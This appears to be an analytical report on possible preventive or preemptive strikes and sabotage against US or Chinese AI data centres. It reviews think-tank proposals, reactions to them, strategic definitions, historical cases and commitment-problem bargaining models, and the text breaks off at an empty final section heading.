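# Preventive and preemptive attacks in the US-China AI competition: escalation risk and legal status

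## The AI competition and the proposals to attack a rival's AI

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and both governments treat it as a source of economic and military power. Some strategists have asked whether one of the two might attack the other's AI projects, by hacking, sabotage or bombing, before those projects yield a system that would overturn the balance of power. Most of the attacks they describe are preventive, meant to stop a danger that may arise later, rather than preemptive, launched because a state believes an enemy attack is imminent.

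The idea of attacking a rival's AI reached newspapers in the United States and China in September 2026. On 27 August, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had published *Superpowers and AGI*, a study by Jacob Stokes, deputy director of its Indo-Pacific Security Program and a former national security official in the Obama administration. The study is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks. Stokes takes no position on whether anyone will build AGI. He assumes a world in which it exists or is about to, and calls his method "informed speculation".

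He divides that future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. The proposals to attack mainly concern the second and third phases.

Two of his nine recommendations to American policymakers concern intervention. One is to run a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might step in to stop China from developing AGI. In such an exercise, officials play through an invented crisis to learn what they would need to know and who would have to decide. The other is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI and a technically competent way to track who is getting close to AGI. Neither the nine recommendations nor the executive summary mentions bombing.

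The RAND Corporation, another American research institute, has run an exercise on a related problem. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants faced a Chinese "moonshot" programme in AI. In the second turn they learned that a leading American company had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI, and that it wanted direct government support. The participants found that they had to judge whether such technical claims were true, and they stressed that the government needed the capacity to do so. Anyone deciding whether to attack would face the same problem with more at stake. Stokes warns that AGI's arrival may be neither discrete nor observable, in which case his phases would blur together and there would be no clear moment to intervene.

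### The strike proposal and the reaction to it

The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Stokes spoke at an online event on 3 September. He urged the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other bodies to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. According to the newspaper, his study asks the government to consider the feasibility of diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic (using physical weapons such as missiles and bombs) measures, including preventive strikes on Chinese data centres before China has AGI. The measures would respond to a surprise Chinese breakthrough, perhaps from the country's strength in robotics. Agencies would have to decide which facilities to attack and by what means, and weigh the risk of a general war.

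Two technology outlets attributed blunter statements to the study. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the line "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes a sequence of options for a state that has fallen behind. The state could first try sabotage, by physical infiltration or cyberattack, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Kinetic attack is "the final option", the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate.

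At least one reader has disputed online that several of these sentences appear in the study, so the exact wording remains unconfirmed. The substance is better supported, since it fits Stokes's published recommendation on intervention, but the headlines overstate it. Even in TechRadar's version, bombing comes last and with a warning, and Stokes is asking for preparation and analysis for now.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, was unpersuaded. He told the South China Morning Post that striking data centres because of how China might or might not use them in future would be "the height of recklessness" and would risk a shooting war between two nuclear-armed powers. Stokes accepts the risk of war, at least enough to tell agencies to plan around it. He has a harder time answering the objection that China's intentions are uncertain,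 because he is unsure of them himself. He writes in the CNAS study that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but that it is not the guiding aim there that it is in Silicon Valley and might never become one. An American president could therefore end up bombing China to stop it from reaching AGI when China was not fully committed to that goal.

Chinese commentators reacted angrily. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the Communist Party-run Global Times, called talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It also objected to the idea of a "preemptive strike", although a strike made before China had AGI, with no Chinese attack in prospect, would be preventive. It argued more persuasively that treating any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids as a strategic threat would set a precedent that puts every country's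 at risk.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of the same paper, wrote on the social network Weibo that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war, according to *美智庫提議軍事打擊中國數據中心*, an article in World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States. He would first hit American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, but he also wanted to hit targets on the American mainland. A ballistic missile with a conventional warhead costs a few hundred million yuan, he wrote, which China could well afford. He called for China to increase its stock of ready nuclear warheads past 1,000 as fast as possible. Hu argued that all this would help avoid war, because the firmer China looks, the less likely a showdown becomes. He is a commentator and speaks for no ministry, but his post is an example of how quickly the prospect of a limited strike on data centres can lead someone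 in the targeted country to propose missile strikes on the American mainland.

### Frontier models, compute and weights

The United States and China are competing to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each is a very large mathematical function with at least hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights.

At the start of training, the weights are random and the model produces nonsense. A program gives it a stretch of text and has it predict the next fragment, called a token. The program compares the prediction with the real token, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on human judgements of its answers and on tasks, such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the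 result.

All this takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and a common rule of thumb for training is

operations ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens).

Training a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, all used at every step, on 20 trillion tokens of text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A single chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need some 3,800 years to do this, and 50,000 such chips running continuously would need four weeks. Developers therefore train frontier models in data centres, large buildings that hold tens of thousands of specialised chips and the power supply and cooling they need. Data centres also run the finished models for users.

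Unlike the data centre, which is big, fixed and easy to find, the weights are easy to move and hide. Once training ends they are a file, which for the invented model would take up around two terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work on China, notes that Chinese companies have released increasingly capable models in this way, while the most innovative American laboratories prefer to keep theirs closed.

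People disagree about what counts as AGI, and nothing in any laboratory's training method marks the point at which a model becomes AGI. Superintelligence is more advanced still, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Much of the fear behind the attack proposals concerns superintelligence more than AGI. The worry is that a state with AGI might use it to speed up its own AI research and reach superintelligence before anyone else could respond.

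### The American lead

The United States is slightly ahead. The South China Morning Post, citing the research organisation Epoch AI, described the American lead in frontier models in September 2026 as a matter of months. This measure is coarse because it compares only models that developers have shown publicly and would not include a secret project on either side.

Chips account for a good part of the American lead. *2028* (2026), a statement on the contest with China by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, calls access to chips the most important ingredient in building AI. American companies design the most capable chips, and the US government limits what China can buy. Anthropic has an interest in the issue, since it competes with Chinese developers and argues for keeping the American lead. But the analysts at CNAS agree that export controls have left China short of compute.

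Other factors are narrowing the gap. President Trump has allowed the American company Nvidia to sell the H200, an advanced AI chip, to China. Chinese developers also use distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models without permission and on an industrial scale since at least 2024, according to *中国外交部：中美都是AI大国 应加强合作*, a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

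In *Red Lines*, Daniel Remler of CNAS assesses Chinese systems by what they can do, for instance in military operations and cyberattack, rather than by the size of the lead, and he wants policymakers to stop describing the competition as a race. This is a reasonable way to judge the danger that a given Chinese model poses. But relative position still matters a great deal in judging who might attack whom, because a state that is behind has the clearest reason to stop the one in front.

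China currently trails the United States in AI, which gives it a motive to attack. American writers have mostly discussed attacks by the United States, but those scenarios depend on a surprise Chinese advance. In a scenario closer to current conditions, an American company is about to build AGI and China's leaders must decide whether to stop it. The sentence about sabotage that Wilkins and TechRadar both quote refers only to "the leading state's AGI systems", which would currently be American. TechRadar also asks whether the same reasoning would justify China in bombing data centres in the United States. The United States has a motive to attack too, because its lead is only a matter of months and it could fear losing it.

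American data centres would make attractive targets for another reason too. David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, argued that data infrastructure is critical to national security because nearly every function of the armed forces depends on storing, moving and processing data at scale (Fortune, 2026). He was defending data centres against local opposition to their construction, but an enemy planner could read the same argument as a reason to attack them. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States.

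### Analysts' proposals and government policy

Others had raised the use of force before Stokes. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who believes that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, argued that countries should be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was worried about such AI being built by anyone, not just by China. In 2025 a group of American strategists proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. By the end of that year military preemption was familiar enough that a CNAS commentary (2025) listed it as one extreme of the AGI debate, with a government crash programme to build AGI at the other.

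All of these proposals come from private individuals. American policy has taken a different course, though some of the same beliefs drive it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces those beliefs to the period after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Officials in the Biden administration came to think that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way against all other states and keep that position. Someone who holds all three beliefs could easily argue for bombing, but the administration instead tried to slow China by restricting its supply of chips.

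The other official theme has been speed. Michael Kuiken, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which gives Congress nonbinding advice, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover on AGI. Meanwhile, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

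The South China Morning Post, TechRadar and World Journal quote analysts, commentators and former officials on the strike proposal, but no serving member of the US government for or against it. Global Times emphasizes the movement of people between the think tank CNAS and the US government, noting that CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. But even its commentary warns only that such ideas could later become official policy.

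There is no known official Chinese reply to the proposal. The closest to one came on 9 September, days after the story broke, when Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded at a press conference to the American accusations about distillation. She urged Washington to stop making false accusations and said that China and the United States, as the two major AI powers, should cooperate more closely. Lianhe Zaobao's account of her remarks does not mention strikes on data centres.

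## How preventive and preemptive attacks differ

Strategists classify first strikes by what the attacker fears and how soon it expects the danger to arrive. According to RAND's *Striking First* (Mueller et al., 2006), a study for the US Air Force, a preemptive attacker wants to strike first rather than second, while a preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later.

A preemptive attacker hopes to gain from striking first, for instance because aircraft are easier to destroy on the ground than in the air. A preventive attacker hopes to gain from fighting now because the balance of strength will be worse by the time the enemy would choose to fight. In principle, a preemptive attacker can count the enemy's existing weapons, but it has to judge whether the enemy has decided to use them. A preventive attacker has to forecast weapons that nobody has built yet.

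A preventive attacker need not believe that war is certain. The Defense Department's definition of preventive war at the time required a belief that conflict was inevitable, but RAND thinks it is enough for the attacker to see an enemy attack as unacceptably likely, given the damage it would do. The looser standard suits AI better, because an American official could fear a China with superintelligence without being sure that China would ever use it against the United States.

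In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy adds that the two kinds of attack differ in attitude. States that preempt do not want war but feel they have no choice, while states that act preventively want a war soon to avoid a worse one later. They may try to provoke the rival into starting it, so that the rival takes the blame. In 1914, for example, German leaders wanted to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. According to RAND, the crisis that July also gave Germany, Russia and France a preemptive motive, because many people believed that an attacking army would overwhelm a defending one. One war can therefore have both motives, and Levy knows of no war caused by the preventive motive alone.

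Levy counts only military responses to an adverse shift in military power, and lists covert action as an alternative to preventive war. Mueller's definition, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), is much wider. It includes missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, against data centres, chip plants, power lines, models or researchers. The wider definition is more useful here because the AI proposals rely heavily on sabotage. There is also precedent for it. RAND counts the 1990 assassination of Gerald Bull, who was designing a "supergun" for Iraq, as a small anticipatory attack.

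### Retaliation, deterrence and aggression

Retaliation is a response to an attack that has already happened. The missile strikes that Hu Xijin wanted China to launch after an American attack on its data centres would be retaliation, however large they were.

Deterrence tries to persuade an enemy not to make the first move, usually by threatening consequences. A state that attacks first has stopped relying on deterrence. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is meant to deter, but if the threat fails and a rival carries out the sabotage, that is a preventive attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes MAIM's proponents using the term "preventive sabotage".

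Aggression is harder to separate from preventive and preemptive attacks, because almost every aggressor claims to be defending itself. RAND distinguishes them by motive. Preventive and preemptive attacks are offensive acts with a defensive purpose, though that purpose does not make them wise or lawful. An opportunistic aggressor attacks because the victim is vulnerable, or to keep the victim from interfering with plans against somebody else.

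### June 1967 and Pearl Harbor

In May 1967 Egypt moved troops into Sinai, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 5 June Israel attacked Egypt's airfields and destroyed most of its air force on the ground. RAND treats this as the classic example of preemption, because Israel struck to avert a coordinated assault by its neighbours, and calls it arguably the only unambiguously preemptive war of the twentieth century.

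Even this case is open to argument, because historians disagree about whether Egypt was going to attack. Menachem Begin, who had sat in the Israeli cabinet in June 1967, said in 1982 that the Egyptian concentrations in Sinai did not prove that President Nasser was about to attack. The classification depends on the attacker's belief, so Israel's strike would still count as preemptive if its leaders mistook an Egyptian bluff for a real threat of imminent attack. But if they had doubts, their other reasons to fight sooner rather than later carry more weight. Israel could not keep its reservists mobilised for long, and its position would worsen the longer Egypt's army stayed in Sinai.

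The Defense Department's definition of a preemptive attack required "incontrovertible evidence" that an enemy attack was imminent. Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt, the textbook case, probably doesn't meet that standard. RAND considers the definition too narrow for anything but legal argument, and this seems right, because a government in a crisis almost never has evidence of that quality. Even a government that expects an imminent attack may decide not to strike first. In October 1973 Israel considered preempting Egypt again but decided against it, because the political damage would have outweighed a considerable military advantage.

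Japan's attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 was a surprise first strike, like Israel's. But Japan wanted to keep the United States from using the fleet to interfere with its planned conquest of Southeast Asia, not to forestall an imminent American attack. It sought the conquest partly for oil, which an American embargo had cut off. RAND therefore classifies Pearl Harbor as opportunistic aggression rather than as a preventive or preemptive attack, though it acknowledges "significant parallels".

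The political scientist Dale Copeland disagrees. According to Levy, Copeland thinks Japan started a desperate preventive war because it expected to decline economically and militarily once trade restrictions had cut it off from resources. Levy accepts this reading and calls Japan an important exception to the general pattern that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger ones that are pulling further ahead.

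The disagreement is mostly about which events the explanation should start from. Copeland's account explains why Japan took such a gamble when it did. But the embargo was a response to Japanese expansion, and a state that could have eased its predicament by giving up a conquest has a weak claim to be acting defensively. Pearl Harbor is best described as an aggressive war with a strong preventive motive. The same mix of motives could arise in the AI competition if a state attacked a rival's laboratories mainly so that it could become dominant itself.

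### The confusion of words

Outside the academic literature, people often say "preemptive" when they mean "preventive". Much of the confusion goes back to President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy of September 2002, particularly its fifth chapter, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*.

The chapter starts from the traditional position that a state may defend itself before it is attacked if an attack is imminent, which usually meant that armies, navies and air forces were visibly mobilising. The White House argued that terrorists and "rogue states" would give no such warning, because they could hide weapons of mass destruction, deliver them covertly and use them suddenly. It concluded that the United States had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat", and that the greater the danger, the stronger the case for acting, "even if uncertainty remains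 as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The White House called this acting "preemptively".

A first strike is still fairly close to preemption if the enemy has decided to attack and only the date is unknown. But the White House also wanted to stop rogue states "before they are able to threaten or use weapons of mass destruction", which is prevention. *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption*, from Brookings, described the administration as arguing for an expansion of the classic doctrine. *Hitting First* (2020), a book on the new policy, records a more favorable view, that the strategy was a timely adaptation of a principle states had long accepted.

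Washington and London called the 2003 invasion of Iraq preemptive, but RAND classes it as preventive, because it would have been preemptive only if Iraq had seemed about to launch an attack that could not have been preempted later. *U.S. National Security Strategy Based on American Values* (Garamone, 2002), an article from the US armed forces' own news service, had already used the word in the wider sense. It defined preemption as attacking a threat before it materialises, which describes prevention, and then gave the 1967 war as a classic case.

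The White House's reasoning about warning applies quite well to AI, since an AI-run cyberattack would not require mobilising an army. The rest of the doctrine applies less well to China. The 2002 chapter contrasts rogue states with the Soviet Union, a cautious adversary that the United States had been able to deter. RAND notes that the strategy discussed dissuading rivals from trying to match American military power but did not suggest attacking them to prevent this. A strike on Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI would go beyond anything the Bush administration proposed in 2002.

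Some lawyers call self-defence "anticipatory" when the enemy attack is imminent and "pre-emptive" when it is more remote, which nearly reverses the strategists' usage. RAND uses "anticipatory attack" to cover both preemption and prevention. This report uses "preemptive" and "preventive" in the strategists' sense, regardless of what a government calls its own attack. It uses "anticipatory" only in the legal phrase "anticipatory self-defence".

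### Five AI cases

The table applies these definitions to a state that is considering an attack on a rival at five different moments.

| Case | What the rival is doing | What an attack on it would be |
|---|---|---|
| A | Planning a very large data centre | Preventive |
| B | Running training that should yield AGI | Preventive, though the chance to act may be about to pass |
| C | Holding AGI that it has not used militarily | Preventive, unless there is reason to think that an attack is imminent |
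| D | Preparing an attack with AGI | Preemptive, if the attack is imminent |
| E | Carrying out an AI-run cyberattack | Neither; the response is defence or retaliation |

An attack on the planned data centre in case A would clearly be preventive. The rival has no AGI and may want the building for ordinary commercial purposes. States have feared civilian infrastructure before. Levy lists the trans-Siberian railway, which would let Russia bring more force to East Asia, among Japan's reasons for going to war in 1904. But because the data centre has not been built, the state considering an attack has years to impose export controls, negotiate or build a larger one.

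Case D is the closest to 1967. The rival has chosen a target and is preparing to attack, and the threatened state wants to disable the attacking system before its operators launch it. If the attack is a year away, striking now is still preventive. The rival's intentions are also still hard to read, because preparations do not prove that it has decided to attack.

A planned preventive attack can give its target a motive to strike preemptively. If China saw the United States readying bombers to attack its data centres and hit the bombers' bases first, the Chinese strike would be preemptive, even though the planned American attack was preventive. RAND warned in 2006 that states expecting an American attack would have strong incentives to strike first.

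In case E the enemy has moved first, so it is too late to preempt the conflict as a whole. RAND likewise classifies the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 as neither preemptive nor preventive, because al-Qaeda had already attacked. Once a conflict has begun, a state can still attack a server before the enemy launches the next wave of intrusions from it. RAND calls this operational preemption and distinguishes it from the decision to start a conflict.

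Case B is hard because the last chance to stop the threat comes long before an attack is imminent, whereas in 1967 the two coincided. Egypt's aircraft were vulnerable on their airfields until take-off, so Israel could wait until an attack looked imminent and still destroy them. Suppose instead that a rival's four-week training run ends on 1 March, and on 2 March the rival copies the weights to a dozen secret sites. It then spends a year developing cyberweapons with the model, and the following spring it decides to use them. A state that waited for an imminent attack would be acting about a year after it lost the chance to stop the model by destroying one data centre. If it bombed in February instead, it would be attacking before the rival had AGI or a plan to use it, and could never find out whether the rival would have formed such a plan.

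Before the February strike, a capability was imminent but an attack was still hypothetical. Someone who wanted to call the strike preemptive would point to the imminent capability. RAND recognised the general pattern long before AGI was an issue, citing Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor and the Cuban missile crisis as cases in which a long-term threat had to be met at once or not at all. It concluded that in such cases the label may not matter very much. That is fair for a military planner, but the label matters a good deal to everyone else, and RAND notes that international law usually accepts truly preemptive attacks and usually rejects preventive ones.

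Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also treat a war over the development of AGI as preventive, whether a state starts it to secure AGI's advantages for itself or to deny them to a rival. The first motive is close to Japan's in 1941.

In case C the rival has the system, but it is hard to tell how close the rival is to attacking. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would first have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, assumes that integrating AGI widely into armed forces and economies would take more than a few years. If they are right, case C lasts for years, and an attack on the rival during that time is plainly preventive. Others expect AGI to improve itself so fast that its owner could have overwhelming weapons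 within weeks. On that view, case C might last only a few days before case D, and a state convinced that its rival was hostile could sincerely describe its strike as preemptive.

Outsiders might not notice when a distant threat, which could prompt a preventive attack, becomes an imminent one, which could prompt a preemptive attack. A data centre being used to plan a cyberattack looks much like one being used to answer customers' questions, and intelligence officers would have no columns of tanks to photograph. This pushes a frightened government towards acting early, when its evidence of hostile intent is weakest. The state that owns the AGI might also attack first. Mueller points out that it could use preventive attacks on rivals' projects to preserve its lead. Whether that counts as defence depends on whether the owner fears what a rival would do with AGI or simply wants to remain the only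 state that has it.

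## Why a state losing ground might attack

The case for attacking a rival's AI project depends on four premises:

1. The project would give the rival a decisive advantage.
2. The rival could not credibly promise to refrain from exploiting that advantage.
3. An attack would stop the project.
4. Attacking would cost less than waiting.

The argument fails if any of these assumptions is false. A small advantage would not justify a war, and a state that could trust its rival's promises could negotiate instead. A failed attack would leave the threatened state facing the same danger and a more hostile rival. An attack that led to nuclear war could easily be worse than anything it prevented.

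*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the RAND version of Burdette and Demelash's study, uses a similar set of conditions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes its four variables in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (2025): the shift in power that leaders expect, how well different kinds of attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes both war and excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger. Leaders who trusted the rival's promises would have little reason to expect either.

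### The commitment problem

War is wasteful, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two equally strong states quarrel over territory worth $100 billion, and a war would cost each of them $20 billion. Each has a 50% chance of winning the territory, so its expected gain from fighting is $50 billion minus the $20 billion cost, or $30 billion. Both would be better off with any division that gives each of them more than $30 billion.

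The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states sometimes fail to reach such a settlement. They may misjudge each other's strength or resolve, since each has a reason to bluff. But Fearon also described a commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side is mistaken. A state that is growing stronger can promise to respect today's settlement, but later it will be able to get better terms by threatening war, and no world government can hold it to its promise. The declining state foresees this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

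The rising state would usually rather grow in peace, and it might offer large concessions to be left alone. But it can hand over only what it has now, while the declining state is worried about what will happen later. Robert Powell developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), in which bargaining breaks down because power shifts too quickly for present concessions to make up for future losses. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals about AI, calls Powell's work a canonical example of how bargaining can break down under complete information.

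A simplified version of Fearon's model makes "too quickly" more precise. Each year, two states divide a stake worth 1, such as influence over a disputed region. The rising state would win a war this year with probability p1, and in any later year with a higher probability p2. The winner takes the whole stake permanently. The declining state suffers a one-time loss of C from war, measured in years' worth of the stake.

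The declining state also values the future somewhat less than the present, giving next year a weight of δ relative to this year. If δ is 0.9, owning the whole stake forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ), or 10.

If the declining state attacks this year, it can expect

(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − C.

If it waits, the most that the rising state can give it this year is the whole stake, worth 1. From next year the rising state will demand as much as it can without provoking a war. That leaves the declining state with only what it could get by fighting at the new, worse odds. Waiting is therefore worth at most

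1 + δ[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − C].

Attacking is better if it is worth more than waiting. Multiplying both values by 1 − δ and cancelling terms gives

δ·p2 − p1 > C(1 − δ)².

If two states are evenly matched (p1 = 0.5), δ = 0.9, and the rising state's chance of winning will grow to 0.6, the left side is 0.54 − 0.5 = 0.04 and the right side is 0.01C. The declining state should attack unless the harm it would suffer from war exceeds 4 years' worth of the stake.

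If the rising state's chance of winning will grow to 0.8 instead, the left side is 0.22 and the formula gives a limit of 22. That limit is too high, because a state should not accept a loss of 22 to fight for something worth at most 10. The formula fails when C is so large that the weakened state would rather surrender everything next year than fight. The declining state's future is worth zero at worst, because the rising state cannot take more than everything. With p2 = 0.8, the weakened state would surrender whenever C is above 2. Waiting is then worth up to 1 and attacking now is worth 5 − C, so the real limit is 4 again. In general, the formula holds only when C is at most (1 − p2)/(1 − δ).

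Beyond a certain point, then, a larger shift does not justify a costlier war, at least if the worst outcome is losing the stake. The speed of the shift matters more than its size. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning still grows from 0.5 to 0.8, but over ten years, in equal steps of 0.03. The declining state would then never gain by attacking, even if war cost nothing. If war did cost nothing, the rising state could keep the peace by giving up 77 per cent of the stake in the first year and slightly less each year after.

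Ordinary diplomacy might therefore be able to compensate the loser if AGI changed economies and armies over a decade, but there might be no concession large enough if it let its owner leap ahead in a year. In the RAND passages that Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash also emphasise speed. They think attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the danger is greater still if leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

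### Why a limited strike does not fit the model

In the model, the loser of a war never recovers, so the winner never has to fight again. Bombing a few data centres would not have this effect, because the rival would still have its government, its army and most of its engineers, and could start rebuilding.

A limited strike is better understood as buying time. Suppose it postpones the shift by two years, and suppose the states divide the stake each year according to their chances of winning a war. Without the strike, the declining state's share would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 next year. With the strike, it keeps the extra 0.3 for two more years. Discounted, that is worth

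0.3 × (0.9 + 0.81) ≈ 0.5,

or about half of one year's stake. A ten-year delay would be worth about 1.8. A state that would accept a war costing up to 4 to settle the contest for good should pay much less for a strike that only delays it.

A strike could still be worthwhile if it did the attacker little harm, as might be true of sabotage that the victim never traced. But the commitment problem would return when the delay ended, and by then the rival would probably be more hostile and have hidden its computers better. The attacker would have to strike again or accept the shift in power. The limited strike could also become the full war that the attacker had hoped to avoid, and that risk has to be counted from the start. Anyone who uses the commitment problem to defend a limited strike therefore has to show either that the delay would be long or that something would change during it, such as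 the attacker building its own AGI.

### Why American and Chinese promises might not be believed

The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, for instance in the UN Charter. Patell and Guest ask how reliable such a promise would be if the United States acquired a decisive strategic advantage. The extreme fear is that the United States would then threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling". A state that feared this would accept a more damaging war than one that expected only to lose influence.

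A state's present conduct is weak evidence of what it would do with far more power. The United States behaves as it does today partly because other countries can retaliate, refuse to trade with it or join its enemies. These penalties might not matter much to a country that dominated the world. A financial penalty that would be large now might be trivial after years of very rapid growth.

Intentions can also change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may be succeeded by someone who thinks differently, or may become more ambitious once domination looks possible. Patell and Guest note that nobody in government has experience with this much power, so a rival might assume the worst.

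Patell and Guest argue that a peaceful state could not prove its good intentions by spending money on a gesture. An aggressive United States would make the same gesture and wait, because it would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack before its system was ready. It could exploit the system afterwards. Only penalties or restrictions that still applied after the United States had gained the advantage would distinguish an aggressive state from a peaceful one, and these are difficult to create.

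Private companies can also add to a rival's fears. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and spoke of an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so the phrase is unlikely to reassure Beijing or Moscow. Amodei does not speak for the US government, but Chinese observers might give that distinction little weight. Patell and Guest cite research finding that when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

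American officials would face the same problem with Chinese promises. If Beijing pledged to use AGI only for economic growth, they would still have to guess what China would do after overtaking the United States.

But a lack of complete trust does not make war inevitable. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to dominate other states. Suppose a leader gives each of these three claims a 60 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are. The chance that all three are true is then about 22 per cent, and at 65 per cent each, it is about 27 per cent.

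That small difference could decide whether the state attacks. Suppose again that the shift is from 0.5 to 0.8 and a war would cost 2, and that the balance stays as it is unless all three fears are correct. Attacking now is worth 3. If the probability of the bad outcome is q, waiting is worth up to 3.7 − 2.7q, so attacking is better only if q is above about 26 per cent. The cautious leader waits and the slightly more worried one attacks. The numbers are invented, but the example supports Patell and Guest's view that a government may not need to make its promises fully credible. Making its rival a little less afraid may be enough. If the rival expects to catch up eventually, the promise only has to last until then.

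### Whether a race would provoke an attack

Katzke and Futerman address the argument about untrustworthy promises to people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. These people usually believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these beliefs, but argue that if they were true, racing would give China and Russia a strong reason to attack the United States.

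In Katzke and Futerman's account, superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it brought a very sudden leap in military power and undermined a nuclear state's ability to retaliate. A rival would regard a project with those aims as a threat to its existence, and might attack American data centres and chip plants before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack preemptive, though it would be preventive.

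They recognise three ways in which the United States could race without much risk of such an attack. Its adversaries could fail to see how important superintelligence is, but this contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The United States could keep the project secret, but a project this large would be very hard to hide. Or its adversaries could believe they might still win the race.

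A Chinese government that expects to catch up in AI has less reason to attack than one that has lost hope. The hope of catching up seems to be the most relevant restraint now, because the American lead is only months. A longer lead could protect the United States from a Chinese breakthrough, but it could also make China more desperate.

Attacking a nuclear power could bring about the destruction that the attacker wanted to avoid, but Katzke and Futerman argue that an adversary might believe it could keep the war limited. It could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and since both sides would want to avoid nuclear war, American nuclear retaliation would not be certain. They suggest that having non-nuclear options could therefore make an attack more likely.

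This account plausibly explains how leaders could talk themselves into a strike, but it is less convincing as a guide to what they should do. Katzke and Futerman's attacker has to destroy enough infrastructure to remove the American lead while keeping the damage small enough to avoid a general war. Too small an attack causes only a short delay, and the United States may not treat an attack that cripples its AI industry as limited.

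Katzke and Futerman also think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and will race only if it expects the other to. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a more pessimistic game, the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage.

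Inspections might be enough to sustain an agreement in a trust dilemma, because a state that could verify its rival's restraint would have no wish to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, the state would cheat even if it could verify that restraint, so the agreement would also need penalties.

Which game is more realistic depends largely on how dangerous it would be to win the race. Katzke and Futerman believe that a state racing to superintelligence could lose control of it, or end up with a government too powerful for any democracy to restrain, so it would prefer that nobody raced. A leader who dismissed those dangers would face something closer to Root's prisoner's dilemma.

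Root finds that the competition becomes less stable when he adds "wonder weapons", repeated play or the possibility of preemptive strikes. The result for repeated play is particularly discouraging because repetition often helps players cooperate. But cooperation can become possible when he also includes risks that build up over time and threaten everyone, such as AI that pursues the wrong goals. This makes the two analyses more similar than their starting points suggest.

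### How likely a preventive war is

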